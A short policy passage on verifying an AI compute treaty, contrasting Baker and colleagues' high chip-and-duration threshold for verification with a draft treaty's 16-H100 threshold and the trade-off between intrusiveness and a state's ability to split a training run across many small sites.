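Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s would cover many more owners, including universities and small companies. A high threshold is less intrusive, but a state could exploit it by spreading a forbidden training run across many small sites.
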